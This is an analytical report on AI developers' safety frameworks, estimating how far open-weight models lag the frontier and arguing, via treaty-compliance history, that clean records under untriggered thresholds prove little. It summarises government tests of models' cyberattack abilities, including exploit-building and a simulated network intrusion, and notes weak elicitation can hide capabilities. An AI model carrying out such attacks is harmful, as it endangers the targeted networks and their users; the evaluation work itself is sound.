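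| Frontier status (Naver 2024, Nvidia) | The developer counts a model as frontier AI | Review it every three months (Naver) or restrict access to its weights (Nvidia) | None |
| Benchmark score (Magic) | A model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench | Prepare dangerous-capability tests, and halt development until they are ready | Any model that passes the fixed score, though Magic need not publish the result |
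| Borrowed rule-out (G42) | A model is no longer weaker than an outside model known to be safe, and early tests cannot rule out danger | Test in depth, then add safeguards or pause if the model has reached a threshold | Models well behind the leaders, once the leaders can no longer rule the danger out |
| No danger threshold (Cohere, Naver 2026) | A new version is significantly worse than earlier ones (Cohere), or a service could have a large impact (Naver) | Fix the regression (Cohere) or assess the service and add safety measures (Naver) | Every significant release or service, but with no limit on catastrophic capabilities |

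## How far below the danger thresholds are these developers, and for how long?

A developer doesn't have to act on its triggered duties while its models stay well below the danger thresholds. How long that lasts depends on when the leading companies' models first reached a threshold and on the developer's lag, the time it takes to match a level the leaders have reached. A threshold that describes a fixed danger doesn't move, so a lag only delays when the developer reaches it. By December 2026, several developers behind the frontier had lags much shorter than the time since leading models first reached a threshold.

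### The first threshold events

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which no earlier Anthropic model had needed. They include measures to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. The threshold is whether a model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use such a weapon. Anthropic said it was applying the safeguards as a precaution. It had not found that Opus 4 could do this, but it said it could no longer rule the capability out as clearly as it had for every previous model.

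OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser and other tools by itself. It was the first system OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it too called the step precautionary. It took the same step for cyberattacks on 5 February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

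In all three cases, the developer acted because it could not rule a capability out, without having proved that the model had it. So "the level of Claude Opus 4" is roughly the level at which a well-resourced developer, after a lot of testing, was no longer sure it could rule the capability out. It isn't a measured amount of danger. Another developer whose model reaches that level doesn't necessarily have a dangerous model, but it would need better evidence than Anthropic had to say that the model is safely below the threshold.

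### How long the others take to catch up

Measuring a lag requires a scale on which old and new models can be compared. Composite indices provide one by combining the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights were released.

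Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a lag measured this way grows daily until the developer releases a better model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better, given the uncertainty in each score. The lag averaged four months, up from three in its previous study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag was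 six months.

Epoch AI thinks these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so an index of public models can understate the frontier.

Government tests support the first of these reasons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves, allowing for how hard each task is. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a much wider gap on a private test than on a public one. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. Z.ai had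 placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Another way to measure the gap is by task length. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the longest cybersecurity task, measured in human experts' time, that a model can complete reliably. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months for the leading models, at 80% reliability, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier. At the faster rate, the leaders can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as a developer six months behind can, compared with 1.7 times at the slower rate. A lag can therefore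 shrink in months while the difference in ability grows. The blogger thezvi made the same point about Moonshot's July 2026 model in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now" and estimating that the model was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

Estimates for the companies that signed at Seoul are patchier. For Mistral, the best recent evidence comes from a competitor, Amazon (2026), which published scores for a range of open and closed models on twelve benchmarks of coding, science and office work when it launched Ergo. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, beat GPT-5.5 on eight of the twelve. GPT-5.5 dates from April, so Mistral was something like six months behind at launch. This is a rough inference, since an earlier model may have reached the same scores and GPT-5.5 did better on the other four benchmarks. Epoch AI's index shows a similar lag for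 an older model. Mistral Medium 3 scored 135 in May 2025, about eight months after OpenAI's o1-preview scored 136.

| Developer | Model | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months (December 2026) | General index, Raschka |
| Amazon | Ergo | 6 months (December 2026) | General index, Raschka |
| Mistral | Large 4 | About 6 months (October 2026) | Inferred from Amazon's comparison with GPT-5.5 |
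| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 6 months (June 2026) | General tests, CAISI |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 8 months (April 2026) | General tests, CAISI |
| Cohere, Naver, G42 | None compared | No recent estimate | None |

In Amazon's table, its model Ergo scored 74% on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, and Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 75%. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 21% and Fable 5.2 scored 73%. The DeepSWE scores alone would not show how far Ergo is behind on long tasks, which are much more relevant to a threshold about working alone for days, such as Microsoft's.

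### Who should have reached the thresholds by now

Claude Opus 4 reached its capability level on 22 May 2025, so a developer less than 19 months behind may have a model at that level by 22 December 2026. A developer with a steady six-month lag would have reached it around November 2025 and matched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks, around August 2026. A developer two years behind would not match Claude Opus 4 until May 2027 or GPT-5.3-Codex until February 2028.

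Every measured lag in the table is well under 19 months and under the ten months that had passed since GPT-5.3-Codex. The conclusion for biology holds even if Epoch AI and Raschka have understated the lag by half.

Epoch AI's scores are a more direct check of general ability. Opus 4 scored 143. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released 64 days after Opus 4 on 25 July 2025, scored 146. Z.ai had passed Opus 4 by December 2025, when it released GLM-4.7 with a score of 145. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty (the interval for Opus 4 runs from 140 to 150), but Z.ai's GLM-5.1 reached 150 in April 2026. So a developer whose best model is still weaker than Opus 4 at the end of 2026 is probably also behind a model that anyone has been able to download for seventeen months.

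This arithmetic can go wrong because general ability and dangerous ability are different. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index, higher than Opus 4, and came out five weeks earlier. OpenAI did not treat o3 as High in biology. Perhaps Opus 4 had more knowledge relevant to weapons, or perhaps the two companies set their thresholds differently. Either way, nobody could have predicted from a general score which model would receive the extra safeguards.

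Kimi K3 shows a larger mismatch between published benchmark results and cyber skills. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Government testers then found it far behind the leading American models at attacking software. A model's general performance can also understate its cyber skills. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind in general but only four months behind on cyber skills, where it matched Opus 4.6.

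Differences between frameworks add more uncertainty, because a model could cross one company's threshold for a kind of danger while staying below another's. Cohere and Naver have no danger thresholds. The arithmetic can still show when one of their models reached a level that worried Anthropic or OpenAI, but reaching that level doesn't trigger any commitment by Cohere or Naver.

### Direct tests of dangerous capabilities

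The best evidence comes from testing the models on dangerous tasks. Nearly all of the public results concern cyberattacks.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is AISI's first public analysis of the gap in cyber capabilities. It uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or taking a program apart to see how it works. They range from problems for a technically minded novice to problems that usually need ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

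GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to which OpenAI applied its High safeguards for cyberattacks. Four months after that decision, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, which had comparable results on AISI's narrow tasks. Z.ai had promised at Seoul to set thresholds and publish a framework, but did neither. The results don't prove that GLM-5.2 would cross OpenAI's threshold, but they make it hard to describe the model as far below it. A model can meet that threshold by automating either complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations, and AISI's tasks test smaller pieces of that work.

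The other test is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and stalled around step 11. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model at cyber tasks even when it came out. AISI gives this test less weight because it has only a few such networks. A stall could also mean that the model cannot follow a long plan, rather than that it lacks the skill for the next step.

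From the two tests together, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. It had made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The two governments' institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the model's results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability it is given, a model must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score depends on how far it gets, from crashing the program to running any code it chooses.

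| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks on which the model could run any code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The ExploitBench average for the leading models comes from the institutes' results, as quoted by The Decoder. The institutes switched off those models' system-level safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

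On these figures, Kimi K3 was far behind the leaders, but in one of its ten runs it completed all 32 steps of the network attack. The institutes concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They noted that the simulation has no active defenders and deliberately includes a path for the attacker. One success in ten against a practice network doesn't meet G42's threshold, which requires the potential for critical damage, but a developer with that result could not reasonably call its model "definitively below" the threshold.

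Later Chinese models are stronger. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 under a title that advertised "Emergent Cyber Capabilities". Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked it the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months before. Epoch AI also tested whether the model could exploit Firefox's security fixes. Browser makers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study it to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That is close to what Amazon's cyber threshold describes, but the threshold also requires the model to find new vulnerabilities, and here the published fixes revealed the flaws.

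There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than American models did, and in more detail. But the test measured willingness and detail, not accuracy, so it is evidence about the model's safeguards and not its knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and cited outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind. If the lag applies to biology too, open-weight models reached that point by about August 2026. This is only an extrapolation, though a plausible one, because biological knowledge tends to improve with general ability.

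None of these tests covers a model from Cohere, Naver or G42. G42 has its own X-Risks Leaderboard, but a developer's ranking of models on tests it chose does not replace an outside evaluation with serious elicitation.

### What can close the gap quickly

A steady lag behind the frontier gives a developer time to prepare, but a sudden jump in capability would remove that time, and such a jump can happen in at least three ways.

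A developer can improve a model it already has. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the new model "uses the same base model" and that every gain came from post-training, which refines a model's behaviour and skills after its main training. A framework that requires new tests only when a developer trains a larger model would miss an improvement like this. Naver's old sixfold rule, which estimated performance from computing power, might well have missed it too.

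A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has confirmed this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

People disagree about how much dangerous capability distillation transfers. A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and merely look comparable on selected benchmarks. Kimi K3 fits that description fairly well, and The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for its weak results at building attacks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that the memorandum's claim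 was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. The later tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 support Lebovic's view, at least for Z.ai, if those models were distilled at all.

The quickest way to catch up is to build on another developer's weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell the result. A company two years behind the leaders could download it, adapt it for its own customers and, within weeks, have a model six months behind them. It would need the computing power to run the model, but not to train it. G42 has already built on another developer's model with K2 Think, a reasoning model it launched with an Abu Dhabi university in September 2025, which started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-32B was fairly small, but nothing prevents G42, Cohere or Naver from starting with a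 much stronger model.

A developer that builds on another developer's model inherits its dangerous capabilities along with the useful ones. It may know less about them than the original developer does, because it didn't choose the training data or see the model improve. Such a developer partly chooses how far it is from a threshold, so how far its last model lagged is a poor guide to how far the next one will.

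### Which developers are still far below

Z.ai is not far below the cyber thresholds. Its June model did as well on AISI's narrow tasks as the first model OpenAI treated as High, and its August model is better. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, are about as close to the thresholds, though DeepSeek V4 Pro was the weakest of the three at sustained attacks.

Mistral probably isn't far below either. Large 4 is about level with GPT-5.5 on Amazon's general benchmarks, and Mistral reported the top score on a test of reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities. No government institute appears to have published a test of Large 4, so this is a judgement from indirect evidence. Amazon's Ergo matches the general level of June 2026, a year after Opus 4. Amazon would need more specific evidence than its place behind the leaders to show that Ergo is below its weapons threshold,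 and its benchmark table doesn't cover weapons or cyberattacks.

In Amazon's runs, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 4% on DeepSWE and zero on two harder tests of long tasks, where even the older closed models scored between 6% and 21%. A competitor's setup may not have suited the model, but such a large gap suggests that Nvidia is still well below any threshold for autonomous work or cyberattacks.

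The main evidence about Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic is that none of them made the open-weight models AISI tested, which it chose as candidates for the lead. They are most likely still below the cyber thresholds, but it would be rash to assume the same for biology. If one of them were a year behind, its best model in December 2026 would match the leaders of December 2025, by which time Anthropic had been unable to rule out the biological danger for seven months. It would reach the level of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2027.

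## What does a clean record show if no threshold was ever reached?

A developer whose models have all stayed below its danger thresholds can truthfully say that it has never broken its promise to act when a model reaches one. But it could say the same if it intended to ignore the promise, so its record gives customers and governments no reason to expect it to act when one of its models does become dangerous.

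### Why reliable and unreliable developers look alike

The argument has four steps.

1. The promise has the form "if a model reaches the threshold, the developer will add safeguards or stop".
2. A developer breaks this promise only if one of its models reaches the threshold and the developer then fails to act.
3. Until that happens, no developer can break the promise, whatever it would do if a model did reach the threshold.
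4. Up to that point, a reliable developer and an unreliable one have the same record, and nobody can tell them apart by looking at it.

Logicians call an "if-then" statement vacuously true when its condition is false. For example, someone who has never borrowed money has never missed a repayment, but a bank learns nothing from this about whether to lend to them.

A developer whose models have never reached a threshold may still be reliable, but its clean record isn't evidence of that. This applies only to duties that a threshold triggers. A missed publication deadline, for example, is evidence of unreliability however weak the company's models are.

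A developer might object that it stayed below the threshold on purpose. For example, it could have kept research on dangerous pathogens out of its training data to avoid building a model that needed heavy safeguards. Its clean record would then be a very good result of the promise. But the record looks the same either way, so an outsider would need to know about the developer's decisions to establish this. The explanation is also unlikely for most developers behind the frontier, because they are trying to catch up. Z.ai, for instance, is unlikely to have advertised its latest model's cyber capabilities if it had been deliberately limiting them.

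### How much a clean record should change an observer's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence, shows how much a clean record should raise confidence in a developer. Suppose an observer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Let q be the chance that a release tests the promise, because the model reaches a threshold or the developer can't rule out that it has. Let b be the chance that the developer breaks the promise when a release tests it. The chance of a breach at any one release is then qb, and the chance of a clean record over n releases is (1 − qb)^n.

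Suppose a reliable developer breaks its promise in 5% of tests (b = 0.05), an unreliable one breaks it in 50% (b = 0.5), and each has released ten models. These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

| Chance that a release tests the promise (q) | Chance of a clean record if reliable | Chance of a clean record if unreliable | Observer's belief that the developer is reliable, after a clean record |
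|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 95.1% | 59.9% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 77.6% | 5.6% | 93% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

With even starting odds, the last column is the reliable developer's chance of a clean record divided by the sum of both developers' chances. In the second row, that is 0.990 / (0.990 + 0.904), or about 52%.

When q is zero, no number of clean releases changes the observer's estimate of the chance that the developer is reliable, whether it started at 20% or 90%. When q is 0.02, the observer would need to see 326 clean releases in a row to become 95% confident that the developer is reliable, compared with five if every release were a test.

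So an observer should count tests rather than releases. If a developer has released ten models and only the last two reached a threshold, its record contains two tests. A clean result in both would raise the observer's belief from 50% to 78%, and the other eight releases would not change it.

Even the reliable developer in this example has a 40% chance of at least one breach in ten tests. If an observer saw exactly one breach in ten tests, the chance that the developer was reliable would still be about 97%, because an unreliable developer would very rarely have so few breaches. On these assumptions, the observer should trust that developer much more than one that has no breaches only because it was never tested.

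Outsiders may also fail to notice a breach. If each breach goes unnoticed with probability u, the record looks clean with probability (1 − qb(1 − u))^n. Secrecy therefore has the same effect as a lack of tests. If every release is a test but outsiders miss nine breaches in ten, a clean-looking record raises the observer's belief only to 61%, as in the third row of the table.

That calculation generously assumes that both kinds of developer are equally good at hiding breaches. Suppose the reliable developer breaks its promise in 5% of its tests and reports every breach, while the unreliable one breaks its promise in half its tests but hides nine breaches in ten. Outsiders then see a breach in 5% of tests for both. The observer can't tell the two apart from their records, so their belief stays at 50% even though both developers face a test at every release.

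### What a run of clean tests can rule out

An observer who doesn't want to choose starting odds can instead calculate how high the developer's breach rate could be, given its record so far. Suppose the developer has passed m tests without a breach, where m is its exposure. If its true breach rate were p, the chance of such a run would be (1 − p)^m. At 95% confidence, the observer can rule out any rate that would make the run less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

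| Tests passed without a breach (m) | Highest breach rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 0 | No bound |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

These figures are limits, not best guesses. An observer who began by thinking every breach rate equally likely would expect a rate of 20% after three clean tests and about 8% after ten. With no tests, the same observer would expect 50%, which comes entirely from the starting assumption.

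Even the leading developers have been tested only a few times by this measure. If the only tests counted are the first time OpenAI reached its High level in biology and the first time it did so in cyberattacks, keeping its commitments both times would rule out only breach rates above 78%. Later models at the same level add more tests, but these are easier to pass because the safeguards already exist.

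Developers behind the frontier have had fewer occasions that tested their commitments, or none that outsiders can count. Cohere and Naver have no danger threshold for a model to reach, Magic has not published its benchmark score, and Z.ai and Mistral had published no threshold by June 2026.

Both calculations treat the tests as independent and equally hard, which makes the developer's record look stronger than it is. If the same managers release three similar models behind the same safeguards, they have effectively made one decision and repeated it twice. A test is also weak evidence if passing it required almost no sacrifice. A developer that delayed a minor model for a week hasn't shown that it would delay its main product for six months.

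### Three sources of slack

Slack can come from a weak model, a high threshold or poor testing. In the table below, three imaginary developers measure capability on a scale of 0 to 100, and a model becomes dangerous at 60.

| Developer | Source of slack | True capability | Score in its own tests | Its threshold | Margin it reports | Is the model dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak model | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 | No |
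| B | High threshold | 70 | 70 | 90 | 20 | Yes |
| C | Weak elicitation | 70 | 40 | 60 | 20 | Yes |

All three developers can report a 20-point margin and no breaches, but only A's margin is harmless. Nobody is in danger from A's current model, though A's record doesn't show what it would do with a stronger one.

B keeps its promise to the letter while selling a dangerous model. It may be acting in good faith, since people reasonably disagree about where serious danger begins, as OpenAI and G42 do over cyberattacks. Z.ai is the extreme case because it has set no threshold at all, so the absence of a breach is no evidence that its models are safe, however good they become at cyberattacks. To judge a developer in B's position, an outsider has to compare its threshold with other companies' thresholds and with independent evidence of what the model can do.

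C's testers missed a capability that its model has. If C promised to act when a model *has* that capability, it has already broken the promise and nobody knows. If it promised to act when its tests *show* the capability, it has kept the promise and will keep it as long as its testing is poor. Magic's benchmark trigger is open to this problem.

Poor elicitation need not be deliberate. A small company may not have anyone who knows how to get a model to plan a cyberattack, or may not want to pay for the computing power. Cohere, Magic and Naver never promised full elicitation, so outsiders have no good reason to assume that these companies would find a dangerous capability if one of their models had it.

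The three kinds of slack also end differently. A can watch its slack shrink as its models improve. B's lasts until its models are far more dangerous than any model without safeguards should be. C's can end as soon as somebody else tests the model properly, and if C has released the weights by then, it can't take back the copies.

An unreliable developer can create B's or C's kind of slack by writing a lenient threshold or running an easy test. A large margin is therefore reassuring only if the developer can show where it comes from. A developer whose model really is weak should be able to do this, since outside testers could confirm the weakness with little work.

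### How treaty scholars met the same problem

In the 1990s, scholars of international law argued over a similar record. Governments seemed to keep most of their treaties, although treaties rarely carried serious penalties. One group, which its critics called the "managerial school", concluded that enforcement mattered little. They blamed violations mostly on ambiguous wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic changes outside a government's control.

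Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion others drew from it. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes unless she also accounts for the difficulty of the pieces.

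Governments choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore proposed measuring a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. High compliance with shallow treaties reveals little about whether states would keep deep ones.

Their model of a trade agreement shows why. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threat of retaliation has to grow too. If the countries discount the future at 5% per period, a threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%. A perfect record under the 5% agreement would therefore be no guide to whether the countries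 would comply with a 30% cut.

To Downs and colleagues, the nuclear arms agreements of the 1970s seemed to fit this pattern. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction, and it allowed the Soviet Union to finish those it was building. The treaty that followed allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Later treaties, including one that reduced certain warheads by about 40%, made much deeper cuts without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledged these treaties as possible counterexamples but doubted that the cuts were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing.

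They also described the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, an unusually ambitious agreement to limit warships that was breached unusually often. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over a 33,000-ton limit. According to a historian they cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. For a time, then, Japan appeared to be complying much better than it was.

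Depth, in this sense, is close to zero for a capability threshold far above a developer's best model, because the developer would have released the model without extra safeguards anyway. Unlike most treaties, such as a tariff agreement that requires roughly the same sacrifice from the start, a threshold promise requires nothing until a model reaches the threshold and may then require a great deal. The commitment goes from very shallow to deep while its wording stays the same, so it would be a mistake to average the early and later years of the record.

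### Keeping a rule and being changed by it

Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguished compliance from effectiveness, which people often confuse. Compliance means that behaviour matches a rule. He used effectiveness to mean how far the rule changes behaviour in the desired direction. "High levels of compliance may signal low effectiveness", he wrote, if the rule requires no more than people were already doing.

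His main example was whaling. For most of their history, the international whaling agreements set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect, but the quotas hardly changed what whalers did, and whale populations crashed. The record also missed breaches. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures and may have gone well over its limits.

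A rule can also change behavior when people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, but they probably drive more slowly than they would without one. In the late 1980s, Los Angeles exceeded the federal limit on ozone pollution on as many as 180 days a year. By 1999 the estimate was below sixty. The city was still breaking the law, but its air was much better, and Raustiala attributed some of the improvement to the Clean Air Act.

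An AI developer that sets a demanding threshold and once releases a model a few weeks before its safeguards are ready has broken its promise, but it may still have reduced risk far more than it would have without the promise. Another developer may keep a promise that never affects any decision. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, a later commentary on the same debate, treats compliance and effectiveness as separate scales, so a rule can score high on one and low on the other. For now, untested threshold promises belong with the rules that have high compliance and little effect.

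Judging whether a rule has had an effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. Most developers behind the frontier would probably have trained and released the same models. The exceptions will mostly involve duties that apply whether or not a threshold is reached. For example, a company that set up a testing team because its framework required one has changed its behaviour, even if the team has never found anything dangerous.

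### Russia's and Ukraine's unused allowances

The slack in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, can be measured in tonnes. The treaty gave each participating developed country a fixed number of allowances for greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. A country complied if it could cover its emissions with allowances or with credits obtained through the treaty's trading schemes.

Russia and Ukraine each promised to keep their emissions at or below their level in a base year, which for most countries was 1990. Their economies had shrunk sharply after the Soviet Union collapsed, and their emissions had fallen too, so both countries were already far below the targets when governments agreed them in 1997. Critics called the surplus "hot air". The final figures are in two reports by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), *Final compilation and accounting report for the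 Russian Federation* (2016) and *Final compilation and accounting report for Ukraine* (2017).

| Country | Allowed, 2008–2012 (billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Emitted | Unused | Unused share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 16.62 | 11.19 | 5.43 | 33% |
| Ukraine | 4.60 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 57% |

Russia could have emitted almost 50% more, and Ukraine more than twice as much, and both would still have met their targets. Their compliance therefore does not show whether either government would have closed a power station to meet its commitment.

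The surplus also distorted the record of the whole group. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all the participating countries complied once trading was taken into account, and that together they beat their target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year. It estimated hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. The method, explained in the earlier *Ex-Post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014), counts as hot air the drop in the former communist economies' emissions between the base year and 1997, since a treaty signed in 1997 could not have caused it. The participating countries had promised a joint cut of 4% and achieved 24%, but the target would have been 22.5% if it had allowed for the drop that had already happened.

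So most, but not all, of the apparent success came from the choice of baseline. Morel and Shishlov calculated that the other developed countries would have complied as a group even without the hot air. Shishlov and colleagues concluded that neither the hot air nor any other special factor they examined was large enough on its own to turn collective success into failure. Nine of the 36 countries emitted more than their targets and had to use the trading schemes to comply. Their targets required them to act, so their records show more than Russia's does, although buying credits may have been a fairly easy way to comply.

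Slack of this kind can last longer than people expect. In 2000, Raustiala warned against judging the former Soviet states' compliance at a single moment, because economic recovery would probably lead them to breach many environmental treaties. The warning was sensible, but no such breaches occurred under Kyoto, and more than a decade after the treaty Russia was still using only two-thirds of its allowance. Slack under AI thresholds may not last as long, because developers are trying to raise the capabilities that their thresholds limit, and a developer far behind the frontier can close much of the gap within weeks by building on somebody else's weights.

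Ukraine also broke the treaty while holding billions more allowances than it needed. To show compliance, it had to transfer enough of them to a special account by 18 November 2015 and then file a report. Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol* (2015) reported that Ukraine missed the transfer deadline despite having about twice as many allowances as it needed. Ukraine's report was also two months late, and its registry had been disconnected from the international system, so reviewers couldn't verify the contents. In UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2016), the treaty's enforcement branch found Ukraine in breach of its reporting duty but said it could not determine whether the country had met its emissions target. Ukraine made the transfers in June 2017, and the branch closed the case that September.

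Ukraine had ample room under its emissions commitment but still failed at a duty that applied regardless of its emissions. Similarly, the AI companies that never published a framework failed at such a duty even though their models were weak. Ukraine's failure was evidence about its administration during a war, as Carbon Pulse noted, but poor evidence about whether it would have cut its emissions if it had needed to.

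### Can a promise work before it binds?

The managerial school made a serious case for giving untested promises more weight than this. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that an agreement changes how governments behave and what they expect of one another, even when it doesn't force a hard choice. They said that nobody could verify the general level of treaty compliance, and they did not rest their argument on a clean record. They treated a general tendency to comply as an assumption, like the rival view that states break treaties whenever it suits them. They defended it by describing the ways promises affect decisions, which apply to AI developers to different degrees.

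Routine is one mechanism. Governments can't recalculate a rule's costs and benefits each time it applies, so officials follow it unless somebody makes a strong case for breaking it. Similarly, a developer that tests every model has staff, tools and a place in the release schedule for the work, so somebody would have to decide to stop testing. Cohere's checks before each launch could create a routine like this, but not one that concerns catastrophic capabilities.

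Testing models gives a developer no practice at stopping a release. An employee who has recorded "below threshold" ten times knows the procedure well but has never had to tell the chief executive that the company's best model can't be released.

Treaty-making also forces governments to work out what they want. Chayes and Chayes describe years of bargaining within and between governments, often involving officials who will later have to live with the result, so the final text reflects interests the parties have considered carefully. Safety frameworks go through much less of this, because a company writes its own, perhaps with outside advice, as G42 did, and no other party bargains over the terms.

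The company can also rewrite the framework by itself, and this is where the comparison with treaties is weakest. An official who wants to escape a treaty must usually argue for a strained interpretation or an open violation, and Chayes and Chayes think that anyone arguing for violation faces a heavy burden of persuasion. A manager who dislikes a threshold can propose revising it. Naver's version 2.0 dropped the outcome that forbade deployment, which the company could do without violating its framework.

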